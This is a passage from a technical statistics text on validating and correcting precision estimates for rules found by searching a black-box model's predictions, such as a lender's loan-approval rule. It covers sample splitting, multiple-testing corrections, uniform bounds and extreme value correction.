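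The theorem behind the method also requires very large holdouts. Its formula gives about 5.5 million records for answering 100 questions, up to the first overfitted one, to within five percentage points with 95% probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, drawing a separate fresh sample for each question would take about 166,000 records in total. Dwork and colleagues say that the theorem's settings are not meant for direct use, and with looser settings Thresholdout prevented overfitting in their experiment with 10,000 holdout records. Still, someone who can generate inputs and query f has little reason to reuse a holdout, because they can draw a fresh sample for each question.

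Another approach limits how much information the analyst gets from the holdout. If all the answers so far fit into k bits, there are at most 2^k versions of what the analyst might ask next, so an error rate of β for a fixed question becomes at most 2^k × β. After three pass-or-fail answers, a 5% error rate could rise to 40%. The increase is smaller if the analyst works down a list of rules and stops at the first pass, because only an unbroken run of failures leads to another test. With ten rules on the list, an error rate of 0.5% per test keeps the total at most 5%. This works only if the analyst is told just "pass" or "fail", since someone who sees that a rule scored 88 out of 100 can adjust the next rule to fit the holdout. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also restricts answers to yes or no, and is intended for confirming findings just before publication.

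### A bound on what selection can cost

Between a fully fresh sample and a fully reused one lie cases where the search saw something of the confirmation data, but not much. Banerjee (2026), in *A Leakage Bound for Confidence Sets after Black-Box Selection*, gives a general bound for them. "Black box" refers here to the selection process, which may be a program, proprietary software or a person trying things out. Let D be the data behind the final interval and S the selected object, such as a rule. If the interval would miss its target with probability at most α for any rule fixed in advance, then for the selected rule

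P(the interval misses) ≤ α + Λ.

The leakage Λ measures how much the distribution of D changes once we know which rule the search selected. For each possible rule s, the total variation distance is the largest difference, over all events, between an event's probability given S = s and its unconditional probability. Λ is the average of this distance over the rules the search might select.

For a given rule s, the set of samples on which its interval misses the true value has probability at most α under the ordinary distribution of D. Conditioning on the search having selected s raises that probability by at most the total variation distance. Averaging over s proves the bound.

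Sample splitting has zero leakage (Λ = 0) because the search uses other records, so knowing its result doesn't change the distribution of D. The interval therefore keeps its nominal error rate.

Banerjee illustrates the bound with 400 observations of 50 independent quantities, all with a true mean of zero. A program picks the quantity with the highest sample mean and reports a 95% interval for it. If the program uses the same data for both steps, the interval's coverage is only 28% (0.975 to the 50th power). If it uses half the observations to pick the quantity and the other half to compute the interval, coverage is 95%, but the interval is 1.41 times as wide because it is based on 200 observations instead of 400.

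A third design adds random noise to the 50 sample means before the program picks the highest. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, interval coverage was 93%. That noise is five times the standard error of each mean, so the program was picking almost at random. For rules with a support of 50 and a precision of 80%, noise five times the standard error would have a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, which would make the search nearly useless.

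The bound can be very loose. For the noisy design, Banerjee's formula for Gaussian noise allows the interval to miss up to 75% of the time, while the observed rate was 7%. His version for short messages is also loose. If the search received one yes-or-no answer from D, this version allows a 64% error rate for an interval with a nominal error rate of 5%, whereas the counting argument of Dwork and colleagues gives 10%. He uses an artificial example that attains the general inequality to show that it can't be improved without further assumptions. In practice, the bound is most useful for designing a study so that Λ is zero. An analyst who has already reused the data can't estimate Λ from them and subtract it.

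The guarantee covers one selected rule. If the search returns several, the intervals must already be simultaneous for rules fixed in advance.

### Discovery and confirmation with AI agents

*Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies sample splitting to evaluations of AI agents. A team compares several workflows, such as one that acts directly and one that plans and verifies first, picks the winner, and then looks for types of task where the winner loses its advantage. The "rules" here are task weights based on features known before the agent starts, such as the length of the goal or the tools required, rather than if-then statements about a classifier. An if-then condition corresponds to a weight of 1 where it holds and 0 elsewhere. The paper estimates the difference in success between two workflows on the reweighted tasks.

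The method chooses a weighting rule on discovery tasks, freezes it, and repeats the comparison on separate confirmation tasks. In simulations with a sample size of 1,000, nominal 95% intervals had 91.6% coverage when discovery and estimation shared data and 93.6% when they used separate data. Xu and colleagues describe these as figures for the worst tercile. The gap was wider at a sample size of 500 (91.3% against 94.4%) and narrower at 2,000 (93.3% against 94.4%).

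Using the same data to choose and evaluate a rule did much less damage here than in Banerjee's simulation. The search had only nineteen candidate rules, and their errors were probably correlated because they all reweighted the same tasks. The two-point loss in interval coverage is therefore a poor guide to the loss after a search through thousands of if-then rules.

Coverage with separation also fell short of 95% because the intervals rely on a large-sample approximation. The shortfall was worse with 40 confirmation clusters, where a cluster is one task with all its repeated runs. Bounds meant to hold for ten claims at once 95% of the time did so in only 90.6% to 93.5% of simulations, across four settings with no real effect. A more conservative method, using the t distribution with a Bonferroni correction, raised this to between 96.4% and 97.6%. For a single if-then rule, the exact binomial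 interval avoids the approximation but still needs independent inputs.

In the method's first real test, Xu and colleagues ran three workflows twice on each of 80 tasks with the language model Qwen3-8B. On the 40 discovery tasks, planning with verification had a success rate 3.75 percentage points higher than the basic workflow, or three more successes in 80 runs. On the 40 confirmation tasks, the two workflows had the same success rate.

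### Approximation trees and stable splits

Fresh inputs can also help choose the rule. A surrogate tree fitted to one synthetic sample may use different conditions from a tree fitted to the next, even though f has not changed. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) generate synthetic inputs at each node until the choice of split is stable.

The candidate splits at a node come from the original training records that reach it. The program generates n inputs that satisfy the conditions on the path, labels them with f, and computes the Gini impurity after each split. Let d be the gap between the best split and a rival. Over repeated samples of size n, the gap varies with a variance of about v/n, where v can be estimated from the sample. The difference between the gaps in two independent samples has twice that variance, so the estimated probability that a new sample would favour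 the rival is

p = P(Z > d√n / √(2v)),

where Z is a standard normal variable. The program adds up these probabilities for all rivals. If the total is at most α, it makes the split. Otherwise it raises the sample size to

n′ = n × (z_α / z_p)²,

where z_α and z_p are the points that Z exceeds with probability α and p. With one rival, n = 1,000, p = 0.25 and α = 0.10, the new size is 1,000 × (1.28/0.67)², or about 3,600. Halving the gap between two splits quadruples the inputs needed to separate them, so the program also needs a cap, after which it takes the current leader.

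Zhou and colleagues tested the method by imitating the same random forest 100 times on each of eight datasets, using six-layer trees, α = 0.1 and a cap of 500,000 inputs per node. A baseline that drew one fixed sample, nine times the size of the training data, produced 100 different trees in 100 runs on five of the datasets. Approximation trees were much more consistent on a depression questionnaire, where one tree appeared 86 times. On a dataset about cars, they took 41 different forms, and the most common appeared 13 times. Because α applies to each split, the risk of getting a different tree grows with the number of splits. A full six-layer tree has 31 splits, and if each had an independent 95% chance of recurring, the whole tree would recur only about 20% of the time.

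*A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (Zhou, Xu and Hooker, 2022) extended the idea to other surrogates, including falling rule lists, which are ordered if-then rules with the highest-risk group first. On data about breast lumps, the most common list appeared in 21% of runs with 1,000 synthetic inputs each. When the program could add inputs up to 100,000, a different list appeared in 94% of runs, compared with 19% of the earlier runs. Both lists contained the same three rules but in a different order, which affects each rule's precision.

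A stable rule still needs its own precision estimate, because the program can pick the same conditions in every run even if the model often gives a different class when they hold. A leaf could appear in all 100 runs and have a precision of 55%. The journal version, *Approximation trees* (2024), reports that raising the cap on synthetic inputs changed only the trees' reproducibility, not their accuracy or fidelity. The samples used to choose the splits also provide little information about the final leaves, since the program may draw no new inputs for a node that it doesn't split. Drawing 1,540 more inputs inside each leaf adds little to the total, since a single split can take hundreds of thousands. These extra inputs have to be drawn after the tree is complete.

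Conversely, a fresh estimate of 82% for the loan rule doesn't show that another search would find the same rule. Both re-estimation and the stability tests also hold the model f fixed, and a model retrained on new applications might lead to different rules.

### Splitting a small dataset

If the lender can't collect new applications and doesn't trust synthetic ones, it has to split the 2,000 it has. Splitting them is also the only way to get a fresh estimate of the rule's accuracy without waiting for new outcomes. The table compares different splits for a rule with 2.5% coverage. The last column gives the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson bound if the model agrees with the rule on every confirmation record the rule covers.

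| Share kept for confirmation | Covered in the search | Covered in the confirmation | Approximate 95% margin at precision 0.80 | Best possible lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 10 | ±25 points | 0.741 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | ±16 points | 0.887 |
| 80% | 10 | 40 | ±12 points | 0.928 |

Showing that the rule's precision exceeds 90% takes at least 29 covered records with no disagreements, and an even split leaves too few for confirmation. Keeping 80% of the records for confirmation provides enough, but leaves the search with ten covered records per rule.

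A smaller search sample also leads to worse rules. In the earlier example, one rule has a true precision of 90% and the other 999 have a true precision of 80%. Halving each rule's support from 50 to 25 cuts the chance of finding the better rule from about 8% to about 2%. The confirmation estimate would still be unbiased, but it would usually be for one of the 80% rules.

Small confirmation sets mostly produce inconclusive results. In simulations by Xu and colleagues with 40 confirmation clusters, weighting reduced the information to that of 20 equally weighted tasks, and their conservative method detected a true ten-point effect only 3.9% of the time. A rule that is not confirmed under such conditions may still be good, so the lender has learned little about it.

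The lender can reduce the margin of error by searching for broader rules. A rule that covers 20% of applications would have 200 covered records in each half, giving a margin of about ±5.5 points. For narrow rules, the remaining option is to use all the records for the search and correct the resulting estimate. Možina and colleagues compared this approach with a 70/30 split.

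## Adjusting bounds and tests for the number of candidate rules

An analyst who uses all 2,000 applications for the search can still report a valid lower bound on the chosen rule's precision. The bound must account for every rule the search could have returned, so it is lower than the bound for a rule fixed in advance. Significance tests need the same kind of adjustment, but they often address a different question.

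### Beating the base rate and having high precision

The lender's model approves 60% of all applications. To test the loan rule against this base rate, the analyst calculates the probability of 47 or more approvals out of 50 if the model approved covered applicants at that rate. This p-value is about 5 in 100 million for a rule fixed in advance.

Many tests of rules aim to control the risk of false discoveries, which are patterns that appear in the sample but don't hold in the wider population. Hämäläinen and Webb (2017) describe the aim this way in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery*.

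A small p-value doesn't establish high precision. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidate rules with a true precision of 80%, every rule beats the 60% base rate, so a test that declares one of them better is correct. But the unadjusted lower bound of 0.852 for a score of 47 out of 50 is too high. With enough data, even a rule that barely beats the base rate gets a tiny p-value. If a rule covered 5,000 applications and the model approved 63% of them, the p-value against 60% would be below 0.00001.

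The analyst can instead test whether the rule's precision exceeds a demanding level, such as 90%. A lower bound gives the result of this test at every level, since it is the lowest precision that the data don't rule out.

### Bonferroni applied to the loan rule

Suppose the search has M candidates and the analyst wants 95% confidence. With the Bonferroni correction, the analyst computes each candidate's lower bound with an error rate of 0.05/M instead of 0.05. The chance that at least one of the M bounds is too high is then no more than the sum of the separate error rates, which is 0.05, even if the candidates aren't independent. These simultaneous bounds remain valid however the program picks its rule.

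For the loan rule with 1,000 candidates, the exact bound L solves

Σ_{i=47}^{50} C(50, i) L^i (1 − L)^(50 − i) = 0.05/1,000,

which gives 0.708 instead of 0.852. This is below the true precision of 80%, as it should be. In that example, the adjusted bound exceeds 80% only if some rule agrees with the model on all 50 of its records, which happens in about 1.4% of samples. The unadjusted bound for the best rule was too high in over 99.9%.

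Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler formula:

L = p̂ − √(ln(M/0.05) / 2n).

With p̂ = 0.94, n = 50 and M = 1,000, the formula gives 0.94 − 0.315, or about 0.63. It is looser because it allows for the variance of a rule with 50% precision, and precise rules have less variance.

The table extends the calculation to the search space described earlier, with twelve numeric fields and nine thresholds each. The adjusted p-value is the original p-value multiplied by M.

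| Candidates | Adjusted p-value against 60% | Exact lower bound | Hoeffding lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000005 | 0.852 | 0.767 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.708 | 0.625 |
| 21,600 (one or two conditions) | 0.001 | 0.657 | 0.580 |
| 1,304,640 (up to three conditions) | 0.07 | 0.596 | 0.527 |

In the widest search, agreement on 47 of 50 covered records isn't enough to show that the rule beats the base rate. Showing high precision takes even more data. With 1,000 candidates, a rule needs at least 94 covered records and no disagreements to get a lower bound above 0.90, compared with 29 records for a rule fixed in advance.

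Splitting the data often gives a better bound. If the lender searched one half of its applications and the model agreed with the rule on 23 of 25 covered applications in the other half, the lower bound would be 0.77. In large samples, an even split gives a tighter bound than Bonferroni once there are more than five candidates. But with Bonferroni, the search can use all the data.

### Which rules to count

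The divisor must count every rule the search could have returned. Webb (2007), in *Discovering Significant Patterns*, criticises programs that divide by the number of tests they run. Such programs usually test only rules that have passed other filters, such as a minimum difference between observed and expected frequencies. The filters select rules that are likely to pass the test, but they don't make it less likely that chance produced those rules. Webb instead divides by the number of patterns from which the program selected the ones it tested.

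The greedy search described earlier could have reached any of the 21,600 rules with one or two conditions, so the lower bound must be adjusted for all of them, which gives 0.657. Adjusting for only the 414 rules the search scored would give 0.723, which is too high.

The count of candidate rules can omit those that the program excludes without using the model's predictions, such as rules that cover fewer than 20 records. It must include rules that the program excludes for having too few approvals, because that filter favours rules that got many approvals by chance.

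Webb tested the correction on 100 random datasets, each with 10,000 records and 100 unrelated yes-or-no variables, so any rule found had to be false. With an ordinary 5% test, his program found the 1,000 rules he asked for in every dataset. Their confidence reached 62%, although the true figure was 50% for every rule. When he divided the 5% threshold by the number of rules in the search space, 12.3 billion, the program found no rules in any dataset. Testing the rules on held-out data also eliminated them all.

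He had expected such small thresholds to reject almost everything in real data too, but they didn't. In a dataset of 3,177 gene sequences, 395 rules passed a threshold of about 1.6 in a trillion. Across ten real datasets, the Bonferroni approach found the most rules in three and a holdout in the other seven. The holdout did relatively better as the search space grew. The tests checked whether the items in a rule are related, so a rule that passed could still have modest confidence.

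If tea drinkers tend to drink coffee, a rule that predicts coffee for tea drinkers who wear a certain kind of footwear will also have confidence above the base rate for coffee, even if footwear is irrelevant. Webb therefore compares each rule with the shorter versions made by deleting conditions. A rule must pass all these comparisons, so adding one can only make it harder to pass, and the number of comparisons per rule needs no further correction.

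The analyst can also divide the 5% unequally among the rules. *Layered Critical Values* (Webb, 2008) sets different thresholds for different parts of the search space and finds more patterns with the same strict control of false discoveries. Suppose the lender allots a third of the 5% to rules of each length. The loan rule has two conditions, so it shares a third of the 5% with 21,384 rules instead of all of it with 1.3 million. Its adjusted p-value falls from 0.07 to 0.003, and its lower bound rises from 0.596 to 0.640. The threshold for rules with three conditions becomes stricter, and the analyst must fix the shares before seeing the results.

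### Holm's procedure and false discovery rates

Bonferroni compares every p-value with the same threshold. Holm's procedure sorts n p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/n, the second with 0.05/(n − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It keeps the chance of any false discovery at or below 5% and accepts every rule that Bonferroni accepts, and sometimes others.

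Holm's procedure helps when the analyst is confirming ten rules on fresh data, because the thresholds rise from 0.005 for the first rule to 0.05 for the last. It doesn't help with the top rule of a search, whose threshold is the same as under Bonferroni. It also requires all the p-values, which a program can't compute for a huge search space. Even if it could, the gain would be negligible. In Webb's example, a search space of 10²⁰ patterns contains a million true ones, and the divisor for the millionth is still almost exactly 10²⁰.

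False-discovery-rate control has the weaker aim of limiting the expected share of false discoveries among accepted rules. For n candidates, the usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most i × 0.05/n, and accepts the i rules with the smallest p-values. If 200 of 1,000 candidates pass, the threshold is 0.01, or 200 times Bonferroni's.

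That is useful for an auditor who wants a list of groups to investigate and can tolerate a few false leads. It gives much less protection to someone who takes a single rule from the list, because the 5% is an average over the whole list. The rule with the highest precision may be one of the false discoveries, especially if it covers few records. If rules are tested against the 60% base rate, a rule with a true precision of 61% also counts as a correct discovery.

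### Shuffling the model's predictions

Bonferroni treats 1,000 nearly identical rules like 1,000 unrelated ones. Westfall and Young's permutation method takes account of overlap by measuring how well the search does when there is nothing to find:

1. Shuffle the model's 2,000 predictions among the applications, keeping 1,200 approvals and 800 refusals.
2. Run the whole search again and record the smallest p-value that any rule achieves.
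3. Repeat this many times, for example 999.
4. Count the shuffles in which the smallest p-value was at least as small as the one for the real rule. Add one, and divide by 1,000.

The result is the adjusted p-value. Shuffling doesn't change the rules' conditions, so rules that overlapped before still overlap. If all 1,000 candidates were copies of one rule, their p-values would rise and fall together, and the method would make almost no correction. The analyst doesn't have to count candidates, because the greedy search is rerun on each shuffled dataset just as it was run on the real data. The analyst must also repeat any tuning and any runs that were discarded. The method needs no new queries to f, but it takes 999 extra searches, and with 999 shuffles the smallest p-value it can report is 0.001.

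Its main limitation is that shuffling gives every rule a true precision of 60%. The method can therefore show that the predictions are related to the applicants' fields, but it can't show that a rule's precision exceeds 85%. Extending the conclusion from the search as a whole to one particular rule also takes further assumptions. Webb points out a related limit in an earlier shuffling method by Megiddo and Srikant. No single way of shuffling the data can test whether every condition in a long rule is needed, because a different condition might be the superfluous one. (Shuffling can also help to correct the precision estimate itself.)

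### Rules that could never pass

Some candidates cover so few records that they couldn't pass the adjusted test even with a perfect score. Tarone observed in 1990 that these candidates can't cause a false discovery, so the 5% can be divided among the rest. LAMP, a program Terada and colleagues published in 2013 for finding combinations of genetic factors, applied this idea to large pattern searches.

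A rule that covers n applications can't have a p-value below about 0.6^n in a test against the 60% base rate. Suppose the lender also recorded hundreds of rare facts about applicants, such as their exact employer, and searched 1.3 million combinations. Only 60,000 of them covered at least 28 applications. Dividing 5% by 60,000 gives a threshold of about 8 in 10 million. A rule that covers 27 or fewer applications can't get below this threshold, since 0.6²⁷ is about 10 in 10 million. The analyst can therefore divide by 60,000 instead of 1.3 million, which lowers the adjusted p-value for 47 out of 50 from 0.07 to 0.003.

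The program uses as its divisor the smallest number k such that at most k rules could reach a p-value of 0.05/k. It calculates k from only the number of records each rule covers and the overall approval rate, without using which covered applicants the model approved. The gain depends on the data. In the search with twelve numeric fields, the method would barely reduce the count because most rules with three conditions cover far more than 28 applications.

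Webb's software uses a similar calculation to save time. If a perfect rule with the same support as the current one would fail the test, the program skips all longer versions of the current rule. This makes the search faster but leaves the divisor unchanged.

### Uniform bounds from learning theory

Counting rules stops working when thresholds can fall anywhere, because the number of possible rules is then infinite. Riondato and Upfal (2011), in *Efficient Discovery of Association Rules and Frequent Itemsets through Sampling*, use the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension instead. It is the largest number of records that a family of rules can divide into covered and uncovered in every possible way. If d is the VC dimension, a sample of size

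(4c/ε²) × (d + ln(1/δ)),

where c is a constant of at most 0.5, is enough to estimate the frequency of every set of items to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The advantage is greatest when the number of patterns is extremely large. One of Webb's datasets lists a shop's 16,470 products, which can form 2^16,470 different baskets. Under the union bound (the argument behind Bonferroni), the sample size depends on the logarithm of that number, which is about 11,400. Riondato and Upfal show that d is at most the number of items in the longest basket, and often less. But for the lender's 21,600 rules, d could be as high as 14, and the formula could require up to 340,000 records for an accuracy of one percentage point, while Hoeffding's inequality with Bonferroni requires only about 68,000.

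The VC dimension ignores how the data are distributed. Rademacher averages take the actual sample into account by measuring how well a family of patterns can fit random noise. Pellegrina, Cousins and colleagues (2020), in *MCRapper*, present an algorithm that computes them and prove the following bound. Let D be the largest difference, over all patterns in the family, between a pattern's frequency in a sample of m records and its true frequency. With probability at least 1 − η,

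D ≤ 2R + 3√(ln(2/η) / 2m).

To find R, the program gives each record i a random sign σ_i, either +1 or −1, and computes

R = max over patterns of (1/m) Σ_i σ_i (a_i − ½),

where a_i is 1 if record i contains the pattern and 0 otherwise. If the family is rich enough for some pattern to pick out mainly the records with a plus sign, R is large. Many overlapping patterns raise it hardly more than one does. Computing the maximum would normally mean checking every pattern, but the algorithm skips any group of patterns that it can prove won't contain the best one.

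A rule's precision is a ratio of two frequencies. If the family includes both "covered and approved" and "covered and declined" for every rule, then

precision ≥ observed precision − D / observed coverage.

As with Thresholdout, dividing by a low coverage makes the result useless for the loan rule. With 2,000 records and 95% confidence, the last term of the bound on D is 0.091, before adding 2R. Dividing that by the rule's coverage of 0.025 gives 3.6, or 360 percentage points. Pellegrina and colleagues also prove a version that uses the lower variance of rare patterns. Even if the noise term were zero and no pattern varied more than the loan rule's coverage, that version would allow an error of almost 78 points in the rule's precision. Riondato and Upfal's sample sizes for rule confidence have the same problem because they grow at least in proportion to 1 divided by the minimum frequency.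 The exact bound with Bonferroni works better for narrow rules because it uses only the 50 covered records and the number of them the model approved.

The fidelity of a whole rule set is easier to bound, because all 2,000 records count towards it. Rückert and Kramer (2004), in *Towards Tight Bounds for Rule Learning*, apply a theorem by McAllester to weighted collections of rule sets. For a single rule set r to which the analyst assigned a weight P(r) in advance, the theorem gives

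true error ≤ observed error + √((ln(1/P(r)) + ln(1/δ) + ln m + 2) / (2m − 1)).

Their experiments measure error against true labels, but if the labels are f's predictions, the error is one minus the fidelity. With a million equally weighted rule sets, the margin for the lender's data at 95% confidence is about eight percentage points. An auditor could therefore learn much about how closely the chosen rule set imitates the model overall but little about the precision of its narrowest rule.

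### Tests at each split of a tree

Conditional inference trees, which Hothorn, Hornik and Zeileis introduced in 2006, use significance tests to decide how a tree grows. At each node, the program tests every field for a connection with the outcome, adjusts the p-values for the number of fields, and stops if none is significant. Otherwise it picks the field with the smallest p-value and only then looks for the best threshold. Because the two steps are separate, a numeric field is no longer favored over a yes-or-no field just because it has many thresholds. Such a tree can serve as a surrogate for f if it is trained on f's predictions.

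A split can pass these tests without producing high-precision rules at the leaves. Suppose a node has 400 applications and splits on home ownership into two groups of 200, with approval rates of 75% and 55%. The p-value is about 0.0003 after adjustment for twelve fields. The split is almost certainly real, but neither leaf gives a high-precision rule.

The leaf's precision estimate can still be too high, because the program picks the threshold and computes the leaf's figures from the same records. The adjustment at each node covers only the fields tested there. It doesn't account for the other nodes, or for an analyst who reads thirty leaves and quotes the best one. To get a valid bound for that leaf, the analyst needs fresh inputs or an adjustment that covers every leaf the procedure could have produced.

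### Simultaneous bounds over subgroups

Auditors who check whether a model treats some groups worse than others face the same problem, because they can define many groups by combining age, sex, race and other attributes. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) compute bounds that hold for all the groups at once. Their method needs only the model's predictions on records not used to train it.

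They bound the difference between a group's average on some measure L and a target. If L is 1 when the model approves an applicant and 0 otherwise, the group's average is the precision of the rule "if the applicant belongs to this group, the model approves". With the target set to zero, the method gives a lower bound on precision itself, without requiring true labels.

The bounds come from the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing records from the existing one with replacement. In each imitation sample, the program calculates how far every group's average has risen above its original value, scales the increase by group size, and records the largest. The 95th percentile of these maxima is t*. With the settings that Cherian and Candès recommend, and for groups that contain at least 1% of the records, the lower bound is

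observed precision − t* × s / √coverage,

where s is the standard deviation of the approvals over all records. Overlapping groups rise and fall together in the imitation samples, so they increase t* less than unrelated groups do. The family can even be infinite, provided its VC dimension is finite, which includes rules that put an upper and a lower limit on each of a fixed number of fields.

For the loan rule, s would be 0.49, because the model approves 60% of all applications. Approvals among the covered applicants vary only about half as much, so the bound is more cautious than necessary for a very precise rule. The guarantee is also only approximate in small samples. In simulations with up to 400 records, nominal 90% bounds held for all groups at once in only 81% to 87% of trials, compared with 88% to 91% with 1,600 records. At the smaller sizes, the error rate was sometimes almost double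 the intended 10%, though Cherian and Candès call the gap minimal. The groups in these simulations were intervals on a single variable. The approximation would be less accurate in a search through thousands of rules that cover 50 records each, so the exact Bonferroni bound is safer there.

Computing t* also requires finding the largest deviation over all groups in every imitation sample. A greedy search might miss it, which would make t* too small and the bounds too high. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) shows that finding a group that a model treats differently is, in general, about as hard as learning to predict the model's decisions from the group attributes. That problem has no known efficient solution in the worst case. A program can check a few thousand rules one by one, but the guarantee is doubtful for families too large to search fully.

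Cherian and Candès use a weaker standard for flagging groups than for certifying them, because a false alarm does less harm than a false assurance. They applied the Benjamini-Hochberg method to COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, using data on 6,781 people. They looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above average, and limited the expected share of flags that were false to 10%. The method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. A group's false positive rate is the precision of the rule "if a defendant belongs to this group and did not reoffend, the model predicts high risk". The flags are therefore about the model's outputs, but the auditor needs true outcomes to know which defendants meet the rule's condition.

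### Rules written by a language model

Some recent programs ask a language model to propose rules instead of searching a fixed list. Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, used GPT-5.2 to write rules that predict which company founders will succeed. These rules describe real outcomes, but an auditor could use the same pipeline to describe f's outputs instead.

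The data contain 4,500 founders, 9% of whom succeeded. The language model received 120 of them, half successful, and wrote 30 rules as short pieces of code. The program tested each rule on all 4,500 founders and kept it if its success rate was above 9%, its p-value was below 0.05, and it covered between 1% and 50% of founders. The program then sent the language model the results and examples of founders the rules handled badly, and prompted it for 30 more rules.

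Mahesh and colleagues don't adjust the p-values for the number of rules. They accept the 5% false positive rate because they later cross-validate a classifier built from the rules. But the program chose the rules using the founders in every test fold, so the cross-validation isn't an independent check.

The missing correction probably weakens the claim that most of the rules beat the base rate only slightly. If all 60 rules were no better than the base rate, about three would have passed the test by chance, but 40 passed. The strongest results would also remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. The rule with the highest reported success rate, for founders with security experience in the security industry, covers 0.38% of founders, and their success rate is 6.54 times the base rate. That is about 10 successes among 17 founders, for which an exact test gives a p-value of about 4 in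 10 million.

The rule's success rate is far less certain. The observed rate is 59%, but the one-sided 95% lower bound is 36% for a rule fixed in advance and 21% after dividing the 5% error level by 60. The rule also falls below the pipeline's 1% minimum coverage, as do three other top rules listed for the second round.

Even 60 is too small a divisor. The language model wrote its first rules after seeing some of the outcomes, and its second batch after seeing results from all of them. Given different founders, it would have written different rules, and nobody can list all the rules it might have written, so there is no valid count for a Bonferroni correction. The reliable approach would be to set some founders aside before the first prompt and test the finished rules on them, using the number of rules tested as the divisor. But a holdout of 900 founders would contain only three or four who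 met the top rule's conditions.

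## Correcting the estimate when no fresh inputs are available

The Bonferroni bound for the loan rule, 0.657 after a search through 21,600 rules, is a cautious limit. A lender with no applications beyond its original 2,000 may also want a best guess that accounts for the search. Some methods produce one by measuring how much the search tends to inflate the figures, and others smooth the figures during the search. Statisticians have also developed tests and intervals that condition on the selection, though most of them assume a kind of randomness that a black-box model doesn't have.

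### Extreme value correction

Možina and colleagues proposed extreme value correction, which compares the chosen rule's score with the best scores the same search finds in shuffled data. This is the same comparison as in the permutation test described earlier, but extreme value correction also converts the resulting p-value back into a corrected proportion.

The conversion needs a score that behaves the same way for every rule when only chance is at work. A raw proportion doesn't, because a perfect score is far more likely on 5 records than on 50. The method therefore uses the likelihood ratio statistic (LRS). It sorts the records into four cells, according to whether the rule covers them and whether they belong to its class, and compares each count with the count expected if the two were unrelated:

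LRS = 2 × Σ observed × ln(observed / expected).

For a single rule with no connection to the class, the LRS approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. The procedure is then:

1. Shuffle the classes among the records.
2. Run the search for rules with up to L conditions and record the highest LRS.
3. Repeat this about 100 times and fit a Gumbel distribution, which describes the maximum of many such scores.
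4. Find the probability P_a that a search of shuffled data would reach the real rule's LRS.
5. Find the LRS that a single rule fixed in advance would exceed with the same probability.
6. Work out how many records of the rule's class would give that LRS, and divide by the support.

The Gumbel distribution has a location μ and a scale β:

P(best score ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)).

A wider search raises μ. Longer rules come from a larger set of candidates, so each rule length has its own μ. In the original version, β is always 2 and μ is the median of the recorded scores minus 0.73, so the shuffles are needed only to estimate that median.

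Možina and colleagues' example has 20 records, half of them positive. A rule with two conditions covers 10 records, 8 of them positive. All four expected counts are 5, so the LRS is 2 × (16 ln 1.6 + 4 ln 0.4), or 7.7. With μ = 3 and β = 2, P_a is 1 − exp(−exp(−2.35)), or about 0.09. A later version of the method doubles this to 0.18, because the search ignores rules with fewer positives than expected while the chi-squared distribution counts deviations in both directions. For a single rule, that probability corresponds to an LRS of about 1.82, which a rule with 6.5 positives out of 10 would have. The corrected figure is therefore 0.65 instead of 0.80. The 2006 version, without the doubling, gave 0.695.

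The loan rule has an LRS of 31.4 when the class is the model's approvals. The table shows roughly what the later version would give if all the candidates were independent.

| Candidates | Gumbel μ | Corrected precision for 47 of 50 | Bonferroni lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 86% | 71% |
| 21,600 | 15.2 | 82% | 66% |
| 1,304,640 | 23.0 | 74% | 60% |

With 1,000 candidates, the correction lowers the LRS by about 14, which is close to 2 ln 1,000. The LRS grows in proportion to the amount of data, so a similar deduction matters much less for a rule with more support. If the model had approved 470 of 500 covered applicants in a sample of 20,000, the corrected precision would be about 93%. A rule that only matches the median winner in shuffled data has a P_a of 0.5. Doubling that gives 1, so the corrected LRS is 0 and the corrected precision is the base rate of 60%.

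### Results on artificial and real data

Možina and colleagues first tried the correction on their 300 artificial datasets, where the uncorrected search had given every rule a figure of 100%. They used the corrected figure both to guide the search and to report its result. The mean squared error fell from 0.119 to 0.007, so the typical error fell from about 34 percentage points to 8. An m-estimate with m = 50 did almost as well, with a mean squared error of 0.009. Both methods removed most of the average excess, but the correction was better at distinguishing good rules from lucky ones. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the true probabilities, compared with 0.70 for that m-estimate.

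A later comparison covered 39 real datasets. The researchers learned rules from half of each dataset and used the other half to estimate each rule's true accuracy. They then ranked seven methods by the error of their estimates, with 1 as the best rank.

| Method | Average rank for error |
|---|---|
| Extreme value correction | 1.644 |
| m-estimate, m = 22 | 3.333 |
| m-estimate, m set from the size of the search | 4.103 |
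| Search by LRS, raw proportion reported | 4.161 |
| m-estimate, m chosen by internal cross-validation | 4.546 |
| 70/30 split | 4.575 |
| m-estimate, m = 2 | 5.638 |

The advantage over every other method was statistically significant. The 70/30 split did surprisingly badly, given that its estimates come from records that the search didn't use. This is probably because only the learning half was split, which left 15% of each dataset for estimating the rules. An estimate from so few records can be far from the truth even if it isn't optimistic, and the error measure penalises both optimism and imprecision. The result is a good argument against splitting small datasets, but it doesn't apply to a lender who can collect thousands of new applications.

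Average ranks also don't show how large the differences are. A method can have a low error because it finds broad rules, whose figures are easier to estimate, rather than because it estimates better. Extreme value correction did find the shortest rules of the seven methods. To check whether its low error came from choosing mediocre rules, the researchers compared the true accuracy of each method's five highest-rated rules. The correction was among the best methods in this comparison and did not differ significantly from three of the m-estimates.

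### Where the correction can go wrong

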